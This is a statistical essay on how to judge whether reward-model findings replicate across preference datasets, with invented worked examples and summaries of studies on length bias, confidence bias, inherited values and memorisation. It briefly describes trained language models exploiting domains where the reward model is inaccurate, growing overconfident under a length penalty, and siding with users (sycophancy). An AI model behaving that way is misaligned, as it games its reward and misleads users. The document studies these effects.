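Lambert concludes that an error of 1 to 3 per cent is unavoidable for most results of this kind. These runs don't support his suspicion that reward models with larger margins are more stable. After the changes, the strong model had an average margin of 2.64 and the OpenAssistant model 0.82, yet both varied by about a point. The average may be the wrong measure, since only pairs with a margin near zero can change which response scores higher.

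A one-point gap between two methods could come from differences in test settings. Researchers should score both methods with the same software, format and batch size. Before they rerun anything, they should decide how large a discrepancy they will accept.

### Five criteria and one invented case

The choice of criterion matters much more with new data. Suppose a study finds method A 3.0 points more accurate than method B, with a standard error of 1.0. Three other teams repeat the comparison on independent datasets X, Y and Z. The table applies four criteria to their invented results.

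| | Dataset X | Dataset Y | Dataset Z | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from method A (standard error) | 1.0 (1.0) | 2.5 (0.8) | −0.5 (0.9) | |
| Same direction as the original | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Significant at the 5 per cent level | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Inside the 95 per cent prediction interval | Yes (0.2 to 5.8) | Yes (0.5 to 5.5) | No (0.4 to 5.6) | 2 of 3 |
| Equivalent to the original within 1 point | No | No | No | 0 of 3 |

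Agreement in direction is the easiest criterion to pass. If methods A and B were equally good, there would still be a 50% chance that at least two of three replications favoured A.

Whether a replication finds a significant gain depends heavily on its size. With a standard error of 1.0, a team would detect a true gain of 3.0 points about 85 per cent of the time, but a true gain of 1.5 points only about a third of the time. The non-significant result on dataset X is therefore weak evidence against the claim. Only one of the gains on X and Y is significant, but they differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the true gain could easily be the same on both.

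The prediction interval shows where a new estimate should fall if the true gain is the same in both studies. It allows for error in both:

3.0 ± 1.96 × √(1.0² + s²)

where s is the standard error of the replication. As *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* explains, this amounts to testing whether the new estimate differs significantly from the old one. The criterion is lenient towards imprecise originals. If the original standard error had been 1.5, the interval for dataset Z would run from −0.4 to 6.4, and a replication that found no gain at all would count as a success.

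In an equivalence test, the team sets a margin beforehand and checks whether the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies inside it. The estimate on dataset Y is only 0.5 below the original, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.6 to 1.6. No replication could have passed here, however large, because the original's error alone extends the interval 1.6 points either way. Equivalence tests are more useful for claims that two methods perform equally well. To show that two methods are within 1 point of each other, a team needs a standard error of about 0.6 or less.

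The fifth criterion is whether the average gain across the replications is significantly above zero. Weighting each gain by one over its squared standard error gives an average of 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.5 and a 95 per cent interval of 0.1 to 2.1. The claim has therefore replicated by this criterion, although the interval excludes the original gain of 3.0 points.

Adding the original study to the pool would raise the estimated gain to 1.5, but that estimate may be too high if researchers publish mainly significant results. Suppose the true gain is 2.0, every study has a standard error of 1.0, and only significant gains are published. The published gains would then average about 2.8. A replication should therefore often find a smaller gain than the original, even when the claim is true.

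Real replications produce the same disagreement between criteria. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, retested 274 claims and found a significant result in the original pattern for 55.1 per cent. Thirteen ways of judging success gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. A well-known psychology project reported that only 36 per cent of the findings it retested replicated, but Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, showed that 77 per cent of the project's new estimates fell inside the 95 per cent prediction interval.

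*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* applied five criteria to each of 97 positive effects. Thirteen effects passed all five and 21 failed all five, so whether the other 63 counted as replicated depended on the criterion. The researchers did not use agreement in direction as a criterion because a finding of no effect has no direction.

A lenient criterion can excuse too much. *Realistic Expectations for Replications* argues that expecting too little of a replication is as bad as expecting too much. The best protection is to choose the criterion before seeing the results. *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, which repeated an older experiment with three scenarios, decided in advance to count the replication as a success if all three went in the original direction, a failure if none did, and mixed otherwise. By that rule the result for method A is mixed, which seems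 right.

### How much the gain varies

The pooled gain hides the fact that the three datasets disagree. A common measure of disagreement is

Q = Σ (gain − pooled gain)² / (standard error)²

which is 6.2 here. If the true gain were the same on every dataset, Q would average 2, its number of degrees of freedom (one less than the number of datasets). It would reach 6.2 only about 4 per cent of the time. The gain from method A therefore probably differs between datasets.

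A random-effects analysis allows the true gain to differ between datasets by treating the three datasets as a sample from many possible ones. The standard method estimates that the true gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The average gain is then 1.0 with a standard error of 0.9, which is no longer significant. On a fourth dataset, the true gain could plausibly lie anywhere from −2 to 4. That range is too narrow, because three datasets give only a crude estimate of the spread.

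Both analyses are correct, but they concern different claims. The simple pooled result supports the claim that A beat B on average across these three datasets. Someone training a reward model on other data needs to know whether A would beat B there too, and the evidence for that is weak.

### Tests over several datasets

Machine-learning researchers faced this problem long before reward models. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends tests that count each dataset as one observation, however many test items it contains. Demšar is wary of averaging gains across datasets, because a point of accuracy may not matter equally on every task and because one extreme dataset can dominate the average.

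The simplest alternative is the sign test, which only counts wins. The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test also uses the size of the differences between methods, but only to rank them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Researchers then add up the ranks for each method's wins. Demšar compares two versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets and gets rank sums of 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so one version is better.

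The sign test and the Wilcoxon test need more datasets than most studies of reward models have. Demšar's table for the sign test lists five wins out of five as significant. But one of two equal methods would win all five 6.25 per cent of the time, so an exact two-sided test at the 5 per cent level needs six wins out of six. The Wilcoxon test also needs at least six datasets. Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on four training datasets, too few for either test to give a significant result even if one kind of label had won every time.

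Testing each dataset separately and counting the significant wins, as many researchers do, can miss a consistent difference between methods. Demšar imagines method A beating method B on a thousand datasets, never significantly. Nobody would believe that A had been lucky a thousand times, yet the count of significant wins would be zero.

Counting significant wins can also exaggerate the number of datasets on which one method is better. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, simulated 100 independent datasets on which two methods were equally good. In 96 per cent of the simulations, at least one dataset still showed a significant win. They recommend a count that has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the true number.

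Their method tests whether A is better on at least u of N datasets, first for u = 1, then for u = 2, and so on until a test fails. One version, named after the Bonferroni correction, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and calculates

p for "at least u" = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

In the invented example, the one-sided p-values are 0.0009 for Y, 0.16 for X and 0.71 for Z. The formula gives 3 × 0.0009, or about 0.003, for a gain on at least one dataset and 2 × 0.16, or 0.32, for a gain on at least two, so only the first result is significant. Holm's related procedure, which identifies the datasets where the effect holds, selects only Y. The gain may well exist on X too, but the evidence doesn't establish it.

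Another version uses Fisher's method, which combines the remaining p-values and can detect many weak effects that point the same way. Dror and colleagues compared two grammar-parsing programs, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English. Mate did better on all seven, but the difference was significant on only two. The Bonferroni count was one and the Fisher count was five. Fisher's method largely answers Demšar's objection, because it treats many small wins as evidence.

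Fisher's method requires independent datasets. Dror and colleagues ran simulations in which two-thirds of the datasets were correlated, with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. The Fisher count was too high in 23 per cent of simulations, and the Bonferroni count was too high in fewer than 5 per cent. They treat datasets as independent if no samples are shared and neither dataset is a transformation of the other. Preference datasets can meet that standard and still share an AI judge, so the Bonferroni count is safer for them.

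With three or more methods, the number of comparisons grows quickly, and some will look significant by chance. Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the methods on each dataset, followed by pairwise comparisons corrected for multiple testing. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) also calls for this correction but prefers Bayesian tests.

### Seeds, test pairs and datasets

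The standard error of a gain has three main sources. Training varies with the random seed, the number that fixes choices such as the order of the examples. The test set contains a limited number of pairs, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Finally, the true gain differs between datasets. If a team uses D datasets and trains S times on each, the standard error of the average gain is roughly

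√[ (τ² + σ_pairs² + σ_seed² / S) / D ]

where τ is the standard deviation of the true gain between datasets, σ_pairs is the error from the limited test set, and σ_seed is the standard deviation of the gain between seeds. More seeds shrink only the last term, while more datasets shrink all three.

Suppose τ is 1.3 points, as estimated above, σ_seed is 2.0, and σ_pairs is 0.9. That value of σ_pairs is about right for 2,000 test pairs if the two methods disagree on 16 per cent of them.

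| Design | Training runs per method | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 datasets, 1 seed | 3 | 1.47 |
| 3 datasets, 5 seeds | 15 | 1.05 |
| 3 datasets, 30 seeds | 90 | 0.94 |
| 12 datasets, 1 seed | 12 | 0.74 |

Twelve runs spread over twelve datasets give a more precise answer than ninety runs spread over three. The first few seeds on each dataset are still useful, because without them a team can't tell whether a surprising result is just a bad run. But the 30 seeds in *ResponseRank* mainly make its result on MultiPref more precise, and they don't show how the method would do on other preference data.

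Teams should also say which of these sources their standard errors cover. If the standard errors for X, Y and Z included only variation between seeds, they would be too small, which would make Q too large. Some of the apparent disagreement between datasets would then be chance variation in the test pairs.

### Why raw accuracies cannot be compared

A method can have the same true gain on two datasets and still show a smaller one where the test labels are worse. Suppose that each test pair has a right answer, a share q of the labels is correct, and the label's errors are unrelated to the reward model's. A reward model with true accuracy a matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

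observed accuracy = qa + (1 − q)(1 − a) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)a

The true accuracy is multiplied by 2q − 1, so any difference between two reward models shrinks by that factor. The table shows a true improvement from 90 to 94 per cent.

| Share of correct test labels | Method B | Method A | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 4.0 points |
| 95% | 86.0% | 89.6% | 3.6 points |
| 75% | 70.0% | 72.0% | 2.0 points |

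Only the labels changed, but in raw accuracy both methods look much worse on the noisiest dataset and A appears to lose half its advantage. The smaller gain is also harder to detect, so a team needs about 3.2 times as many test pairs at q = 0.75 as at q = 0.95 for the same statistical power.

Researchers can estimate q, the probability that an annotator is right, from how often two annotators agree. If both have the same q and their errors are independent, they agree on a share q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which is 62.5 per cent at q = 0.75 and 90.5 per cent at q = 0.95. The formula fails where no right answer exists, or where annotators make shared or systematic errors, such as an AI judge's bias toward long answers.

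Where the formula applies, it changes the gain to expect from a replication. Suppose the original gain of 3.0 points came from a test with q = 0.95, and dataset X has q = 0.75. The predicted gain on X is then 3.0 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 1.7 points, which is close to the observed gain of 1.0. If Z were as noisy as X, its prediction interval would run from −0.4 to 3.7, and the observed gain of −0.5 would still fall just outside it.

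Accuracies can fall within a narrow range, as they do on PPE's human votes. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, lists results for the hard prompts in that set. The best entry, a combination of several AI judges, agreed with 68.6 per cent of the votes, and a naive model that rewards verbosity agreed with 59.8 per cent. Skywork's larger reward model, which scored about 94 on RewardBench, agreed with 56.6 per cent. A two-point gain is a large part of the useful range on such a test but may mean little on an easy benchmark.

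### Which outcome has to recur

Besides accuracy, a team may care about calibration or about the policy, the language model trained with the reward model. A finding can replicate on one of these outcomes and fail on another. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, for example, soft labels usually improved calibration on PPE but had no consistent effect on accuracy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the goal is a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model. However, testing policies takes substantial resources. For PPE, Frick and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each scored the responses. The response a model scored highest became the chosen one in a preference pair, and the rejected one came from a random rank. The researchers trained a separate policy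 on each model's pairs with DPO and collected 12,190 votes from Chatbot Arena users.

The nine policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the untrained model they started from was rated 1178. On the usual scale for such ratings, the best policy would beat the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Four of the policies rated slightly below the untrained model, though these gaps are within the margin of error.

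A reward model's accuracy on individual votes best predicted the ratings of policies trained with it, while how well it ranked 20 chatbots barely predicted them. On hard prompts, Skywork's larger model ranked the chatbots nearly as users did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.69 for OffsetBias. Yet the policy trained with OffsetBias received a rating of 1200, and the one trained with Skywork's model received 1173. Skywork's model also had the better Brier score, 0.07 against 0.20, but PPE calculates this score from the ranking of chatbots, so it doesn't measure calibration on single pairs.

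Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the policy's rating better than its average score across categories. Using the weaker categories raised the correlation between accuracy and the policy's rating to 0.80. They suggest that a policy learns to exploit domains where its reward model is inaccurate, which is another reason to report accuracy by domain.

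PPE's correlation of 0.77 is based on only nine reward models, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and highlighted the best, which tends to make that measure look better than it is.

RewardBench 2 provides a larger test with different methods. Malik and colleagues had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each question on seven standard tests, then had 113 reward models each pick the best answer. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks.

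The result was different when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, roughly what DPO achieved with the same kind of data. Within this range, a ten-point gain in reward model accuracy would have hardly improved the policy.

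Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO training. Policy performance fell most when the reward model and policy came from different model lines, for instance when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu policy. It also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Because the best reward model depends on the training setup, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a top reward model to their own starting model.

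A claim about preference data can hold for one outcome and fail for another. In one study, reward models were trained from five base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the Skywork preference data, the Tulu preference data, or both. For all five base models, Skywork's data gave a higher average on RewardBench 2 than Tulu's. But reward models trained only on Skywork's data did badly in PPO with Tulu's prompts. Someone who replicated the accuracy result and then chose Skywork's data for that PPO run would have chosen wrongly.

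Combining the two datasets gave the best average score with all five base models. It also gave the best score on the ties domain, which tests whether a reward model gives equally valid answers similar scores and ranks them above wrong ones. In mathematics, the combination never did better than both single datasets, and with two base models it did worse than either. Each figure is for the best of several training runs, which adds some noise. The claim that combining the datasets helps is therefore well supported for the average score but poorly supported for mathematics.

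### Predicted moderators and excuses

If a method fails on a preference dataset with AI labels, its inventors may reply, perhaps correctly, that it works only with human labels. *Research Into Evidence-Based Psychological Interventions Needs a Stronger Focus on Replicability* notes that hidden moderators can cause a failure when a replication changes the design of a study. Any new preference dataset makes such a change.

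But such a reply is nearly always available. Preference datasets can differ in at least seven features, from the prompts to the team that built them. Suppose each feature has two possible values, and each dataset gets one at random. The chance that a given feature is the same for X and Y but different for Z is one in four. The chance that at least one of the seven fits this pattern is 1 − (3/4)⁷, or 87 per cent. The inventors could very likely have found an explanation for Z's failure even if it were due to chance.

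With more datasets, a feature is much less likely to separate the successes from the failures by chance. If the method had worked on five of eight datasets, the probability of this would be 1 in 128 for any given feature and about 5 per cent for at least one of the seven features.

A difference between datasets supports a claim if the researchers predicted it before seeing the results and the prediction could have failed. The label-noise formula allows such a test because it predicts the size of the difference as well as its direction. A team could estimate q for a new dataset from its annotators' agreement and publish the expected gain before training the models. A gain of about 1.7 points on a noisy dataset would support the original finding of 3.0, while a gain that stayed at 3.0 would count against the label-noise explanation.

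The team also has to test the difference between the gains. A significant gain with human labels and an insignificant one with AI labels don't show that the label source matters, because the two gains may be nearly the same. In the invented case, the gains on Y and Z differ by 3.0 points with a standard error of 1.2, which is significant on its own. But a researcher who picks this comparison because its difference is the largest of three has to correct for that choice, which raises the p-value from about 0.01 to about 0.04.

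The National Academies quote a passage saying that it can be hard to judge whether a replication's methods or results are "sufficiently similar" to the original's, whichever way the results turn out. If dataset Z's AI labels would excuse a failure to replicate a claim about human labels, then a success on Z should not count as replicating that claim. Researchers can avoid this dispute by stating beforehand which datasets the claim covers.

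A moderator proposed afterwards is still a useful hypothesis. The inventors of method A could test theirs by having people relabel dataset Z and then retraining with both methods.

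## Whether learned biases recur across datasets

A reward model's bias can come from the labels, the language model it was built from (the base model), or the training itself. A bias in the labels may not recur when different judges label a new dataset, but a bias from the base model should recur whatever preference data the developers use. Researchers have looked for three biases in more than one dataset or reward model: a preference for longer answers, values that differ between base models, and memorised exceptions to crude rules.

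### The preference for longer answers

A reward model with a length bias scores the longer of two responses higher even if it is no better. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found this bias on three training datasets: WebGPT's questions, technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack), and RLCD, whose pairs come from a language model given one favourable and one unfavourable prompt. Balancing the training pairs so that longer and shorter responses won equally often worked on Stack but failed on RLCD. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reported a similar result on HH-RLHF, where language models trained with DPO wrote much longer responses than the ones people had preferred. In this early work, the bias had the same direction on datasets with very different label sources.

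Newer reward models don't fit this pattern. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five finished reward models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, because padding a solution doesn't change whether it is right. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one of similar length (171 words), then rewrote the correct one to be longer (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is the short or the long version.

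The table gives the results and two correlations between score and response length. The first pools all the responses in RewardBench 2. The second averages the correlations within sets of 64 responses to the same prompt, using prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests.

| Reward model | Picks correct solution, ordinary length | Picks correct solution, padded | Correlation, RewardBench 2 | Correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval |
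|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

The old DeBERTa model does no better than guessing on ordinary solutions but usually picks the correct one when that one is padded. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution is padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest this can create the opposite bias. Some of the loss may also come from any mistakes the language model introduced when it rewrote solutions at nearly three times the length.

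The correlations between length and score give a different impression, because nine of the ten are positive. However, the pooled correlation is poor evidence of bias, because prompts that need long answers may also attract high scores, and the correct responses in the benchmark may be longer. Comparing responses to the same prompt removes the first problem, and the correlations are then much smaller. Depending on the test, a researcher could therefore report that current reward models score longer responses higher, lower or about the same.

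These five reward models cover fewer than five independent datasets. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so they are weak evidence about reward models in general, but they help show where the bias comes from. They start from different base models and all penalise padding, so the direction of the bias probably comes from the preference data. The HelpSteer3 experiments also suggest this. The English and multilingual models had the same base model, but long wrong answers misled the English model far more often.

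The claim that reward models favour length has held on older datasets, at least in direction, but not on newer ones. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that reward models often let length override correctness, and that whether they favour longer or shorter responses depends on their training data.

### When length is a sign of quality

Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question or explain more steps. A reward model that favours them may be judging well, so a correlation between length and score can't show that it is biased. The GSM8K test mostly avoids this problem by padding an answer that was already correct. A user might reasonably dislike the padding, but few would prefer a wrong solution to a wordy correct one.

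The objection also suggests how balancing lengths can create a bias toward shorter responses. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs. In 40 of them, the longer response is better and always wins. In the other 60, the responses are equally good, and judges pick the longer one 36 times. Longer responses therefore win 76 pairs and shorter ones win 24. To balance the dataset, a builder randomly discards 52 of the pairs that longer responses won. Among the equally good pairs that remain, the longer response wins about 11 and the shorter one wins 24. The shorter response now wins about 68% of the equally good pairs, up from 40% before balancing.

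In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) formally define a feature such as length as spurious if the expected true quality of a response, given the prompt and the response's other features, doesn't depend on it. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which other features are included. If longer answers are better only because they contain more correct facts, length is spurious when the number of correct facts is included and relevant when it isn't. Preference data can't fully settle whether a feature is spurious, because they record people's choices and not true quality.

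### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction for length can also push a language model towards a different fault. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, using the Llama-based Skywork model from the table. They adjusted its scores to penalise length:

adjusted score = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

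The experiment used four random seeds at each of three penalty settings, with λ equal to 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the language model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, with AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

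The researchers call this bias substitution. They attribute it to hedges adding tokens and reward models already favouring confident answers, so that a length penalty pushes training towards confidence. Fein and colleagues provide evidence that reward models favour confident answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure" before some answers to questions from four test sets. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and test set, the reward model usually preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to a wrong answer with it. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA. When only the correct answer carried the hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by 9 to 31 points. Unlike the length bias, the bias against hedging runs in the same direction in the old reward model and the new ones.

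Still, the training experiment doesn't establish that the reward model contributed to the overconfidence. A language model penalised for length might drop its hedges and some of its reasoning regardless of which answers the reward model scores highly. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would test this. The experiment also used only one reward model, one starting language model and one set of prompts, so bias substitution still needs replication on other preference data.

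Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed test set cannot tell a successful correction from a harmful one. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the trained language model gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The result depends on the starting model, which a reward-model benchmark never sees. If one starting model's short answers are blunt and another's are as careful as its long ones, the same length penalty will make the first model blunter and leave the second unharmed. The corrected reward model gets the same benchmark score either way.

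An earlier method estimates the overall relation between length and score and subtracts it. Across the five reward models, it cut the average size of the correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to all prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter responses. The comparison within prompts is more relevant when a developer uses the reward model to choose among answers to one question.

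Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution (one bias replacing another). Twelve measured an improvement in the trained language model or its selected responses but didn't track a stated set of other biases. The researchers recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), and using at least two starting models. Their own experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but in a separate sample of 14,375 responses about personal conflicts, those that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

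The two papers are not independent. Fein, Lamparth and Mykel Kochenderfer co-wrote both, with different colleagues on each, and tested length corrections on the same five reward models. A replication by another team should include reward models trained on data unrelated to Skywork's.

### Values inherited from the base model

Some biases appear to predate the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) claim that Llama-based reward models favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", more than Gemma-based models do, and that the Gemma-based models favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Psychologists call these two groups of values agency and communion, respectively.

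The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score single words as answers. Using such short answers makes it possible to score a model's entire vocabulary, rather than a sample, and find its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. For the main comparison, they ranked 263 words from a dictionary of agency and communion, using ten leading reward models from RewardBench and 54 wordings of the question. Four of the models were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Half of the wordings asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

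When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, so they could not come from a general tendency to score certain words higher whatever the question. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring words from the full vocabulary, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

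A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. But these differences had the same direction whether the question was about the best thing or the worst thing, so they may reflect a tendency to rank these words higher whatever the question.

The ten reward models are not ten separate tests, because they come from five developers and at least six of them trained on Skywork's preference data. For this claim, shared data are partly an advantage, since two reward models that differ only in their base model make a cleaner comparison. One developer had trained a Gemma model and a Llama model on the same preferences. In earlier work, the Gemma model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

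Christian and colleagues then looked for the same difference in the base models, before any reward training. They compared the probability that each language model gave to a word as its answer, using this score:

½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. If "Freedom" has a probability of 40 per cent under Llama and 5 per cent under Gemma, its score is 0.225 × 2.08, or 0.47. The first factor keeps the score low for words that neither model would use. A word with probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but a score close to zero.

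In a comparison of the small instruction-tuned versions of the two models, "Freedom" had the highest score in the whole shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The agency and communion words showed the same pattern in versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, so the values predate the preference data used to build the reward models.

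### Whether more preference data removes inherited values

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings to see whether preference data could overcome the difference. They used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset and four subsets of Unified-Feedback with 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs. The two datasets don't overlap.

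With Skywork's data, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stayed roughly constant. The Gemma model's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did the Llama model's scores for communion words such as "families", but the gap did not close. With Unified-Feedback, training on more preference pairs reduced the final gap, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. They chart the remaining gaps without giving numbers, so the size of the reduction is hard to compare with other studies.

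They also conclude that the source of the data made little difference. The evidence is thin because Skywork's data appear at only one size, between two of the Unified-Feedback sizes. A fair comparison would train on equal numbers of pairs from both datasets, at several sizes and with several random seeds. Training on the larger subsets also took more steps, though the early plateau with Skywork's data suggests that extra steps alone don't close the gap.

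The 100,000-pair figure doesn't hold for other base models. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 pairs. With Skywork's data, the gap seemed to widen during training. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's language ability, which may also preserve its values.

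The direction of the difference between Llama and Gemma is well supported, since it recurs in finished reward models, in new training runs on two datasets and in the base models. The size of the difference in practice is less certain. Preference datasets contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing in the world, so they probably overlap very little with this test, and the base model has more influence where there is little relevant training data. Christian and colleagues cite similar results from earlier searches for high-scoring multi-word answers. A stronger test would compare full-length answers that are equally good but appeal to different values.

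### Memorised exceptions in PRISM and Community Alignment

Verhoeven and colleagues studied two datasets that serve a similar purpose but record preferences differently. Participants in PRISM rated each response from 1 to 100, while those in Community Alignment picked the best of four responses.

The researchers measured memorisation of a preference pair as

average probability of the right choice when the pair was in training − average probability when it was held out

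A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 has a memorisation score of 0.05, so training on it barely helped the reward model. A pair with averages of 0.85 and 0.35 scores 0.50, because the model would usually get it wrong without training on it.

They then trained a small network to predict these averages from features of the pair, and estimated how much each group of features contributed. The table shows the average size of each contribution.

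| Features | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, held-out pairs | Community Alignment, seen pairs | Community Alignment, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which language model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | Does not vary | Does not vary |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
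| Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Two results held in both datasets. First, length and complexity mattered at least twice as much on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The reward models relied on a crude preference for longer, more complex responses when judging held-out pairs, and memorised the training pairs that broke this rule. Second, strength of preference mattered much more on training pairs. The reward models became most confident about training pairs with a clear winner but were less able to recognise such pairs among the held-out ones. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory, since an ideal reward model would learn the clear cases as a general rule and memorise only the difficult ones.

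The agreement about strength of preference is weaker than it looks because the two datasets measure strength differently. In PRISM, it is the difference between one user's two ratings. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers estimated strength from how different users had responded to the same prompt, which measures agreement between people. The training also differed. For PRISM, they added the user's ratings to the loss, following a method from Llama 2 that requires a wider margin where the preference is stronger. This change could produce some of the pattern by itself, but probably not all of it, because the pattern also appears in Community Alignment, which has no ratings to add.

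The reward models memorised different accidental features in the two datasets. In PRISM, the main one was which language model wrote each response. This doesn't vary in Community Alignment, where the main feature was whether the user belonged to the second recruitment wave, which was less educated. Reward models trained on PRISM also easily learned that users prefer a response that complies, and had to memorise the cases in which a user preferred a refusal. Community Alignment has too few pairs in which one response complies and the other refuses to test this reliably.

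Whether this counts as a replication depends on how broadly one states the claim. Community Alignment can't be used to test the claim that reward models memorise exceptions to their preference for certain language models. It supports the claim that reward models memorise accidental features of a dataset, but that claim is so broad that almost any dataset would support it. Holding out a whole recruitment wave or all the responses from one language model would be a more demanding test.

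Other work partly supports the finding about language models. Fein and colleagues calculated how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated the results with scores from their five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. For text typical of Llama 2 7B, the correlations ranged from −0.21 to 0.16. The reward models were therefore all sensitive to style, but the style they favoured partly depended on the reward model. Some of the correlation may reflect quality, because some language models write better answers.

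PRISM and Community Alignment have fairly independent participants and responses, but the same team trained all the main reward models from the same base model, Llama 3.2 1B. A partial repeat on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter version gave very similar results. The team trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on new pairs was highest after the first and then fell from 65 to 63 per cent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 per cent on Community Alignment. Their results may therefore overstate how much a reward model memorises when its developers stop training at peak accuracy.

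### Telling the three origins apart

Each origin predicts a different response to changes in the data.

| Origin of the bias | Where to look before training | Change that should weaken it | Change that should leave it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
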